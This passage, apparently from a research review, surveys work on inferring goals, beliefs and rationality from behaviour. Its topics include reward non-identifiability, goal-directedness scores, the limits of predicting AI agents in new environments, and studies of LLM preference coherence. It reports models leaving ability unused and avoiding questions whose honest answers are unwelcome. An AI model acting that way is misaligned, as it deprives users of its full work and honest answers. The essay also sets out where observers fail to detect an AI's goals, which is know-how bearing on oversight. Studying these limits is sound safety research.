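Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that pursues a goal imperfectly from one that wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

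The first three steps hold for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write, but the fourth is a conjecture about people. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to biases such as anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced their offers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human goals and errors would have to quantify each such effect.

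The conjecture is less convincing for software designed around an explicit objective. The shortest description of Stockfish's moves is probably something like Stockfish itself, a search procedure plus a way of scoring positions. The sensible explanation is then about as short as the empty ones, so simplicity still does not pick it out.

All of these pairs predict the same actions as long as the agent stays the same, so someone who only wants to forecast the current purchasing program can ignore the theorem. The theorem matters for predicting what a more capable version would do, as the last column of the table shows, and for helping the agent get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which the helper's shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

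### How accurate do the extra assumptions have to be?

People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, we might assume that printing the total price next to each offer would correct the purchasing program's mistakes without changing its goal. If the program then buys at $100, we conclude that it had been forgetting the delivery charge. The theorem still allows another reading, in which the program wants low sticker prices when totals are hidden and low totals when they are visible. We reject this reading because of what we already believe about purchasing programs.

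Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes two ways researchers have tried to improve on the standard assumptions. Some add known biases to the model by hand, and others try to learn the link between rewards and actions from data. Neither approach will produce a perfect model of a person, so it is important to know how much damage a slightly wrong model does.

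Skalse and Abate (2024) study this mathematically. Suppose a learner assumes one link between rewards and actions while the agent follows another. They call the learner's assumption robust, up to some chosen error, if the reward function it infers is always within that error of the true one. They measure the error by how differently the two reward functions rank policies, because comparing the reward values directly can mislead. Doubling every reward changes the values but not the ranking, and two sets of tiny rewards can be numerically close yet rank policies in opposite orders. Their analysis suggests that even a very mild mistake about how the agent chooses can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function.

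If a Boltzmann-rational agent choosing between A and B picks A 50.1% of the time, an observer concludes that it prefers A. If a small quirk missing from the observer's model lowers this to 49.9%, the observer concludes that the agent prefers B. The error is harmless if the options are almost equally good. But an agent with very low precision will also choose almost evenly when one option is far better, and then the error is serious. The observer can't tell which case applies without knowing the agent's precision.

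This result shows what can go wrong, and a given application may do much better. Someone who wants to copy a skilled driver, for instance, doesn't need the driver's true reward function, only one that leads to good driving. Skalse and Abate address the harder task of finding out what an agent actually wants.

### Inferring how much an agent computes

Another weakness of the Boltzmann formula is that an action's probability depends on how good the action is, but not on how hard that is to discover. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. The agent goes to the orange star when the route there is easy to find. In a second maze, that route is just as long but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star instead. The Boltzmann formula makes the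 same prediction for both mazes because the rewards and distances are the same. An observer who sees the agent only in the second maze might wrongly conclude that it prefers blue.

Jacob and colleagues instead assume that the agent runs a search procedure and stops after a certain amount of computation, which they call its inference budget. They look for the rewards and budgets that together best explain its actions. Many search procedures improve their answer step by step and can stop at any time, so one long run shows what the agent would have done with each smaller budget, without a separate run for each.

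The researchers tested the method on artificial agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. It inferred how many steps each agent looked ahead almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model's estimates of precision also did not differ significantly between the agents that looked one and 20 steps ahead. However, the researchers had built these agents to choose in exactly the way the method assumes.

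The new method's advantage almost disappears with people. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out, all the models identified the right colour about 83% of the time. In chess, the new method predicted 44.2% of human moves, compared with 43.8% for a rival that also models search but adjusts a different setting. The inferred budgets still seem meaningful, because they rise with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available.

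Taking an agent's computation budget into account is promising for observers of AI systems, who can often control that budget directly. If an agent switches from blue to orange when it gets more time to think, limited search explains its earlier choices better than a taste for blue does. But the method requires knowing roughly what kind of search the agent runs, so it still depends on one of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

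### Is there a goal to find?

All of these methods will return a reward function even for a system that has no goal in any useful sense. Orseau and colleagues therefore compare two kinds of explanation. A device responds to its inputs by fixed rules, with occasional errors. An agent chooses actions that best serve some goal, also with occasional errors. The observer starts with even odds and updates them according to how well each kind of explanation predicts the behaviour:

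P(agent) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

M(agent) is the average probability that agents with various goals and error rates would behave exactly this way, and M(device) is the same average for devices. There are far more possible devices than goals, so a device explanation starts at a disadvantage unless the behaviour follows a simple rule.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be explained as an agent whose goal was any one of the balloons, or as a device that chose each move from its previous move and whatever was in front of it. The table shows how badly each explanation predicted the path. Lower scores are better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the better explanation by about 2.7.

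| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| The same path, if agents may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
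| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

The triangle that wandered for 66 steps still counts as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a device would have been even less likely to get there. A system can therefore be far from optimal and still have a recognisable goal. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent if the observer's list of possible agents includes ones that switch goals, and as a device if it doesn't.

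*Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares a goal with chance instead of with a device. Its score is built from Boltzmann-style models of an agent that pursues a stated goal. For a single decision, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the precision β at which the model best predicts the agent's choices.
2. Take the average logarithm of the probabilities that this model gives to the agent's actual choices.
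3. Subtract the same average for a model that chooses at random.

Suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also moves towards it 80% of the time, and its average log probability is −0.50. Random choice between left and right gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

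The score does not depend on resolving the ambiguity between precision and stakes. Doubling the value of the cheese halves the best-fitting precision and leaves the score unchanged. The careful and careless agents in the first table would therefore get identical scores. This is reasonable for a measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour, but it means the score does not measure how much the agent has at stake.

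In an experiment on a grid beside a cliff, an agent's goal-directedness score fell towards zero as researchers made its actions more random. The score also fell when they enlarged the target area, although the agent still acted optimally. Many policies reach a large target, so reaching it is weak evidence of aiming for it. When the method had to find the goal instead of being given it, the score stayed high, because the method found a narrower goal that fitted the agent's path better, the nearest part of the target.

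A theorem in the paper shows that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, if a purchasing program can influence next month's profits only through this week's stock, it will score at least as high for stock as for profits. Observers therefore don't need to wait until next month to find evidence of a goal, but they can't tell from the score whether stock is the program's goal or only a means to profits.

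The two tests can disagree. If each of a thermostat's actions is the only best way to keep the chosen temperature, it gets the maximum score for goal-directedness, because its goal predicts its actions perfectly and chance does not. Orseau and colleagues' device comparison would set the goal against an equally simple rule and find that both explain the behaviour about equally well. The goal-directedness score is therefore better for judging whether a result is an accident, and the device comparison is better for judging whether describing a system by its goals adds anything to a list of rules.

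Both tests also depend on the observer's choices. The first needs a list of possible devices and goals, and the second needs a list of outcomes that the agent might care about. If the second list includes the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. If the list omits the outcome that the agent really pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and adds that methods that look for goals inside a system also have trouble separating goal-directed systems from others. This fits Dennett's view of the intentional stance as an observer's tool, but it means a score is only meaningful alongside the list of outcomes used to calculate it.

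A high goal-directedness score also applies only to the situations in which the observer measured it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* warns that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of the environment.

### Predicting a competent agent in a new environment

Suppose an observer has overcome these difficulties and knows both the agent's goal and that the agent pursues it perfectly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that the observer often still cannot predict what the agent will do in a new environment, because they don't know what the agent believes about that environment.

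The paper treats an AI system as if it had a world model, which describes what causes what, and makes two main assumptions. The first is competence, which the paper calls grounding. It means that the system's world model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched the system. The second is optimality, which means that the system always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. The observer sees the circumstances, decisions and outcomes, including the utility, and must have seen every decision tried at least occasionally.

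Many world models may fit these observations. The observer can exclude a decision in a new environment if some alternative is better under every world model that fits. The system is weakly predictable in that environment if the observer can exclude at least one decision, and strongly predictable if all but one can be excluded. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the excluded decisions are the dangerous ones.

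The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. A patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can see which type a patient is.

| Type of patient | Blood pressure level | Good outcome with A? | Good outcome with B? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
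| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so an AI that maximises good outcomes prescribes B. Suppose doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. Patients of types 1 and 4 were already at level 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. The other 60% were at level 0, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment at level 1.

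Treatment B certainly works for types 1 and 4 and may or may not work for the rest, so its success rate with the second drug could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Treatment A certainly works for type 4 and fails for type 1, so its success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. B could do up to 40 percentage points worse than A (40% against 80%), and A could do up to 80 points worse than B (20% against 100%). The observer can't exclude either treatment.

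Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that fit all the observations. In the first, B works for 80% of patients who take the second drug and A for 20%. In the second, A works for 80% and B for 40%. An AI with the first model prescribes B and an AI with the second prescribes A, although both had behaved identically and perfectly until then.

If the first model is true but the AI believes the second, it will help 20% of patients when it could have helped 80%. The AI is still maximising exactly the right objective, using beliefs that were correct wherever anyone had checked them, but an observer would probably blame incompetence or a hostile goal. KataGo's losses to ring attacks may partly have the same explanation, since its moves could have been sensible choices based on bad evaluations.

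When can the observer exclude a treatment? Let p be the share of patients in the original environment who were already at level 1. Let s(A) be the share who were at level 1 and did well on A, and s(B) the share who were at level 1 and did well on B. When the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the paper's condition for excluding A reduces to:

s(B) − s(A) > 1 − p

The left side is B's proven advantage, and the right side is the share of patients whose response to the change is unknown. In the example the left side is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so A remains possible. If more patients had been at level 1 from the start, with A still working for half of them and B for all of them, the observer could exclude A once the share at level 1, p, exceeded two thirds. The condition is exact, so if it fails for every pair of decisions, any of the decisions could be the one that the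 system's world model favours.

Observers can infer more if they have seen the system perform competently in several environments, since each environment rules out more world models. Knowing something about causes also helps. Suppose the observers and the AI both know that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery. Patients who were already at level 1 are then a fair sample of how everyone responds at that level. This means B works for all patients and A for half, so the AI will prescribe B. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker version of this assumption also narrows the range.

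Observers do worse if they know less about the change. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, but not what, an observer can never rule out any decision, however much behaviour they have seen. Even in the original environment, observers cannot infer some of the AI's beliefs from its behaviour. Suppose a decision is fair if the patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Whatever the AI does, some world model that fits its behaviour implies that its decisions are fair, so observers cannot infer from behaviour alone that it means to be unfair. They also cannot infer that it comes close to being fair.

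### Agents that are only roughly right

No real system satisfies these assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues also loosen them one at a time. The table shows the smallest advantage that each treatment could have over the other, on a scale whose lowest value is −1. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's smallest advantage is above zero.

| What the observer knows | Smallest advantage of B over A | Smallest advantage of A over B |
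|---|---:|---:|
| The AI is fully competent, and everyone will take the second drug | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a proxy that is at least 90% likely to count a good outcome as good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI is fully competent, and 90% of new patients are at level 1 for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1.00 |
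| The AI is fully competent, and blood pressure will change in some unknown way | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Small errors in the AI's beliefs or goal widen the range, but behaviour is still evidence. The proxy result assumes nothing about how well the proxy matches good outcomes in the new environment, but it needs a figure for how well they match in the old one, and the observer can't see the proxy. If that figure is zero, the bounds fall to −1.

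The last assumption to loosen is optimality. An approximate maximiser may not notice, or may not act on, a small difference in expected utility. Bellot and colleagues represent this by a margin, λ. An observer can exclude a decision only if some alternative is better by more than λ according to every world model that fits the observations. In the simplified condition above, this gives:

s(B) − s(A) − (1 − p) > λ

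Suppose 90% of the original patients had been at level 1, and that A again worked for half of them and B for all. The left side would then be 0.9 − 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. An observer can rule out A if the AI reliably notices differences of 0.2, but not if it sometimes ignores differences of up to 0.4. Limits on optimisation therefore make a system harder to predict by a definite amount, and they matter most when the options are close in value.

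The margin is a simplification because it assumes that the system never makes a mistake larger than λ. A Boltzmann-rational system has no such limit, so an observer can say only that larger mistakes are unlikely. With a precision β of 10 and a difference of at least 0.35, it would prescribe A at most 3% of the time. In either case, the observer needs a value for λ or β. They can estimate it by watching the system choose between options whose values they know, but they then have to assume that it will be the same in the new environment.

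## Do current models use their full abilities and choose consistently?

Researchers can estimate the size of a language model's errors by giving it tasks in which they know the value of every outcome. A low score may mean that the model cannot do better or that it is not using the ability it has. To tell which, researchers need an estimate of what the model could have achieved.

### Ability that goes unused

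Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, get this estimate by testing models on the parts of a task separately. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and measure it as:

GD = (R(actual) − R(random)) / (R(full use) − R(random))

R(actual) is the model's average score on the whole task, R(random) is the average score from choosing at random, and R(full use) is the average score the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A result of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than chance. A clumsy model can still get a 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has, whereas the score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* falls as an agent gets clumsier.

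The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the instructions explain that repeated measurements help. Suppose two of the blocks are 9 cm and 9.5 cm tall. A model that measures each once will identify the taller one about 65% of the time. If it averages ten measurements of each, it will be right about 89% of the time.

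Everitt and colleagues estimate R(full use) for this task in four steps:

1. They ask the model to estimate the height of one block, with nothing else to do, and record its errors.
2. They take the true block heights from the tower task and add errors drawn from that record.
3. They pick the two blocks that now look tallest and note the true height of the resulting tower.
4. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

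For example, suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. Random towers average 16 cm and the best is 18 cm. If the model could average 17.8 cm despite its measuring errors, but its actual towers average 16.9 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5.

In the second task, the model divides blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. The third task also requires it to build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines the earlier ones, so the model must measure, plan and build. Each of the eight models attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

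Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have fallen short only on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then built worse towers than they could have. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. The length of the conversation did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

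Taking few measurements may be rational. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly. A model that gives weight to brevity could reasonably accept a slightly shorter tower. An experimenter could test this explanation by deducting a stated amount for each measurement and checking whether the model measures more when the deduction is small. The original tasks had no such deduction, so their results show only that the models did not fully pursue the goal in their instructions.

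The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, because they often made up the environment's replies. So the scores are poor evidence about systems in late 2026.

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) tests newer models, but its measure does not separate a model's ability from its use of that ability. The measure, "rational value risk", is the expected utility of ideal answers minus the expected utility of the model's own. In mathematics and programming, a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the ideal is always 1, so the risk is the error rate. A model that cannot solve a problem therefore gets the same score as one that could have solved it but did not. On competition problems from 2025, the risk was 0.43 for GPT-5.5,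 0.41 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.89 for the older Qwen2.5-72B. In conversation, Qian and He use DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers as the ideal, so the measure partly reflects how much the judge prefers that model's answers.

One of Qian and He's results does point to unused ability. On a standard set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate fell from 45% to 21% when they took the most common of 32 answers instead of using only two, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 9% to 4%. The models had not changed. On many problems, their most likely answer was correct, but a user who asked only once could still get a wrong one. The improvement took 16 times as much computation, so whether to use this method depends on how much a correct answer matters.

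### Changing method as problems grow

A model that economises on computation should choose its method to suit the problem. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, tested whether models do this, using puzzles where two of several variables determine an outcome. For example, two switches in a row of several might control a lamp that lights only when both are on. The model sees records of past switch settings and whether the lamp was lit, and must find the right pair. It can test one pair at a time against all the records, or go through the records and eliminate whatever they rule out. There are only 3 possible pairs with 3 switches, but 120 with 16.

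Hu and colleagues gave 3,000 such puzzles to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Next Thinking, and to their counterparts without special reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next Instruct. With three variables, the models mostly tested pairs, but they moved towards elimination as the number of variables grew. The exceptions were rules like "exactly one of the two switches is on" (exclusive-or, or XOR) and its opposite, where the DeepSeek models used elimination less than on other rules and the Qwen models hardly used it.

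Hu and colleagues see this as resource rationality that emerged without any reward for saving computation. In their explanation, a model has to keep a list of the possibilities it has not ruled out, which is worth the effort only if the list shrinks quickly, but under XOR it shrinks slowly.

A calculation shows that this depends on what the model has to keep track of. Suppose half of the 16 switches are on in one record. The table shows how many of the 120 pairs remain possible:

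| Rule | Pairs left if the lamp is lit | Pairs left if it is dark | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both switches are on | 28 | 92 | 77 |
| Exactly one switch is on | 64 | 56 | 60 |

On average, the XOR record rules out more pairs. But when the lamp is lit under the first rule, the model can cross out all eight switches that are off and continue with a list of eight. Under XOR, it can't cross out any single switch and has to remember which combinations remain. The explanation therefore works if the difficulty lies in keeping track of the remaining possibilities. That is plausible, but Hu and colleagues did not measure how difficult each method is.

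The models may instead have learned this pattern from worked examples in which people list every pair in small puzzles and eliminate candidates in large ones. This would not rule out resource rationality, since Lieder and Griffiths also expect most of the optimising to happen through learning. The test is whether the models switch methods at the puzzle size where switching saves computation, and whether they switch at a different size when computation is penalised more heavily. An experimenter could test the second by deducting points for each word of reasoning.

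The number of pairs and the number of records together explain only a modest part of the variation in method (a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 0 means they do not help prediction), so other factors may have a large influence. Another language model classified the methods and agreed with human labels on 86% of a test sample. Hu and colleagues also suggest that longer reasoning may reflect a limited ability to keep track of intermediate results rather than a deliberate allocation of effort. The XOR exception is the best evidence that the models respond to more than the size of the puzzle.

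### Mistakes that fit a mistaken map

A model may also choose badly because it has misread the situation. Bellot and colleagues showed that an observer may be unable to tell what an agent believes from its actions alone. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore tried to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small reasoning model from OpenAI, as it moved one square at a time towards a goal on a grid drawn in text.

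The model chose optimal moves about 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Every move was optimal on grids without inner walls, but only 67% were in full mazes. The errors therefore depended on how hard the route was to find, and rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference.

The researchers also added a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Another grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than without the key (71% against 76%), but with about 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues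 suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the last grid could think that collecting keys was one of the model's goals.

To read the model's beliefs, the researchers trained probes, small separate networks that predict what is in each square from the model's internal activity. The best probe was right about 70% of the time. It placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map decoded from these predictions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map.

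This suggests that many errors come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal, but three caveats apply. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded one, so the real grid still predicted its moves slightly better. Some matches must also be luck, because on an open grid two of the four directions are often equally good. In full mazes, where lucky matches are rarer, the decoded map accounted for only 37% of the errors. Finally, the model's moves did not change when the researchers altered the internal activity that their probes read, one layer at a time. To affect its behaviour, they had to alter all layers at once, and at other points in the text. The model may therefore contain a map that probes can decode but that it does not use to choose its moves.

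### One ranking or several?

Even when a task has no set objective, unlike the block and grid tasks, observers can check whether a model's choices fit any single ranking. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose between described outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and fitted one noisy utility function to the answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Utility Engineering* found stronger and more coherent preferences in more capable models.

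Wang and colleagues found the same trend when 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, had to carry out whichever task they chose. On a set of 200 questions, the chance that a model's choices among three options formed a cycle fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67.

Cycles can become rarer without any change in the underlying ranking. If a model follows a ranking with probability q on each pair, the chance of a cycle among three options is:

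q × q × (1 − q) + (1 − q) × (1 − q) × q = q(1 − q)

Choices among three options form a cycle 25% of the time when the model chooses at random, 9% when it picks the higher-ranked option in each pair with probability 0.9, and about 3% when that probability is 0.97. More decisive choices therefore produce fewer cycles even if the ranking stays the same. A model that always picks the first option also produces cycles 25% of the time if the order is random, and several models had a strong bias towards one position. Without those models, the correlation on the questions was −0.60. On a second set of questions about professional tasks, it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

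Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how consistently a model behaves. The results are weaker evidence that more capable models have more orderly goals, since part of the improvement may come from losing a habit of favouring one position. The trend also doesn't hold for every pair of models. When models judged long answers in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), the rate of cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o but 15.3% for the newer Gemini-2.5.

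Whether a model counts as consistent also depends on the standard. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two standards for choices between seven moral principles. The weaker requires a model to agree with a fixed ranking at least half the time on every pair, and the stricter requires 90%. A model that followed a ranking 55% of the time would meet the weaker standard, yet its choices would form cycles in about a quarter of the triples of principles.

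Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether cycles are just noise around one ranking. If a model's choices come from fixed scores plus independent noise of the same kind, and it prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. They measured how often and how badly seven open-weight models (7 to 35 billion parameters) broke this rule, and compared the results with what such noise would produce. They used two factual tasks (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life) and two subjective ones (which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit).

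In nearly all cases, a single noisy ranking could not explain the choices, and the inconsistencies remained when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several rankings, picked at random. This can produce cycles in the same way as the company board's votes did. A model that used the three board members' rankings equally often would show each of the board's circular preferences two thirds of the time. The table gives the effective number of rankings in their fitted model, which is 1 when a single ranking does all the work:

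| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Chawla and colleagues conclude that language models reflect plural preferences, but the factual tasks suggest a more mundane explanation for some of the results. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet fitting the answers required about two rankings for GPT-OSS-20B and nearly five for OLMo 3 7B. Those models may rely on different clues for different pairs, such as a city's fame for one pair and its state for another, and a mixture of rankings can fit that pattern too. Under either explanation, a single utility function would misdescribe these choices. The study does not settle whether this also applies to the much larger models at the top of Wang and colleagues' list,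 where cycles are rarer.

### What models say and what they choose

How consistent models' values appear depends strongly on how researchers question them, according to work by Rozen and colleagues cited in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026). The paper also cites *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which found large differences between the principles models state and their choices in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that those choices were hypothetical too. A model responding to a story about a runaway trolley does not control a real trolley, so the comparison is between two kinds of statement.

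In the study's own experiments, models had to do the task they chose. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, they chose the shorter one more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, choosing them over otherwise similar questions only about one time in seven, by the study's estimate.

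These are tendencies rather than errors, because nobody told the models what to aim for. They also don't show that models do tedious work badly when they have no choice. Wang and colleagues mention a study by Zhou and Ackerman (2026) that used models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. A utility function that fits a model's choices between tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how hard the model works on any one of them.

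In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 how likely a patient was to have a disease, and separately whether they would diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. If a model treats a missed disease as four times as bad as a false alarm and cannot defer, it should diagnose whenever the probability is above 20%, because at 20% the expected harms of the two mistakes are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). By comparing the stated probabilities with the decisions, the researchers could estimate how much weight each model gave to each kind of mistake, though only in relative terms because they used the Boltzmann formula.

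The decisions were fairly consistent with the estimated weights. But all the models had difficulty describing those weights when asked and adopting different ones when instructed to. An observer who wants to know how such a model weighs missed diseases against false alarms should therefore rely more on its decisions than on its description of them. The method assumes that the probability a model gives is the one it acts on. Yamin and colleagues varied how they asked for the probabilities and got similar results, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

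### Prices that a trader could exploit

Inconsistent preferences cost money only when somebody trades on them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, hotel or apartment. They also asked how much the price of one option would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If a model answers that someone would pay up to $200 for hotel X and $260 for hotel Y, and both cost $180, it should also answer that Y's price would have to rise by $60 to make the person indifferent.

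The answers disagreed persistently, especially between the two kinds of question, so no single set of dollar values could reproduce them. Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers, so random variation between runs does not explain the disagreement. They also compared the value given for a direct change with the sum of the values given for its steps. Suppose an assistant thinks it is worth $60 to move from hotel X to Y and $50 to move from Y to Z, but only $90 to move from X to Z. If it accepted trades at these valuations, a trader could use it as a money pump, charging it $110 for the two steps and then paying it $90 to go back to X. The assistant would end up with its original hotel and $20 less. Ford and colleagues only checked the answers, so their study does not show whether a model would agree to such trades or first notice that they lead back to the start. The valuations are also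 guesses about somebody else's preferences, and a model can guess inconsistently without having inconsistent goals of its own.

A system built from several models can be exploitable even if each model is consistent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) gives an example in which different models in one system estimated each party's chance of winning New York's 2026 election for governor. The three estimates were 83%, 26% and 24%, which add up to 133%. If the system bought a ticket on each of the three results for 83, 26 and 24 cents, and the winning ticket paid $1, it would spend $1.33 and collect $1 whoever won. It could avoid the loss by scaling the estimates down to a total of 100%, but only if some part of the system has access to all three.

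## Do models' errors become more random or more systematic?

As models become more capable, they make fewer errors, and the remaining errors may become more systematic or more random. More systematic errors would make a model look increasingly like an optimiser with the wrong objective, while more random errors would make it look like a system that pursues its objective unreliably or has no stable objective.

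### Are smarter things less coherent?

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent things behave less coherently, and surveyed a small group of scientists to test the idea. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, describes the survey. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked these entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis. Among living things, AI models and organisations alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

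The survey asked about coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on the critical post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that these are different properties. A thermostat beats Google on the first two because it has one simple goal and Google has many. But an entity can have many goals without undermining itself the way a person does who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment. The first wording is closest to preference coherence, the property that money-pump arguments are about.

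The people who ranked coherence in the survey often disagreed, which suggests that they read the question differently. They may also have ranked clever entities low because they did not understand what those entities were doing, much as Go players misjudged AlphaGo's endgames. *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* calls Sohl-Dickstein's arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions. The survey is better evidence about how people use the word "coherent" than about how intelligent systems fail.

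### Four answers to one question

Hägele and colleagues replaced these judgements with a measurement. They split a model's error into bias, the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, the part that changes.

Suppose the correct answer to a question with four options is A, and a model answers A, A, A and B on four attempts. One way to do the split is:

1. Write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The average of the four answers is (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0).
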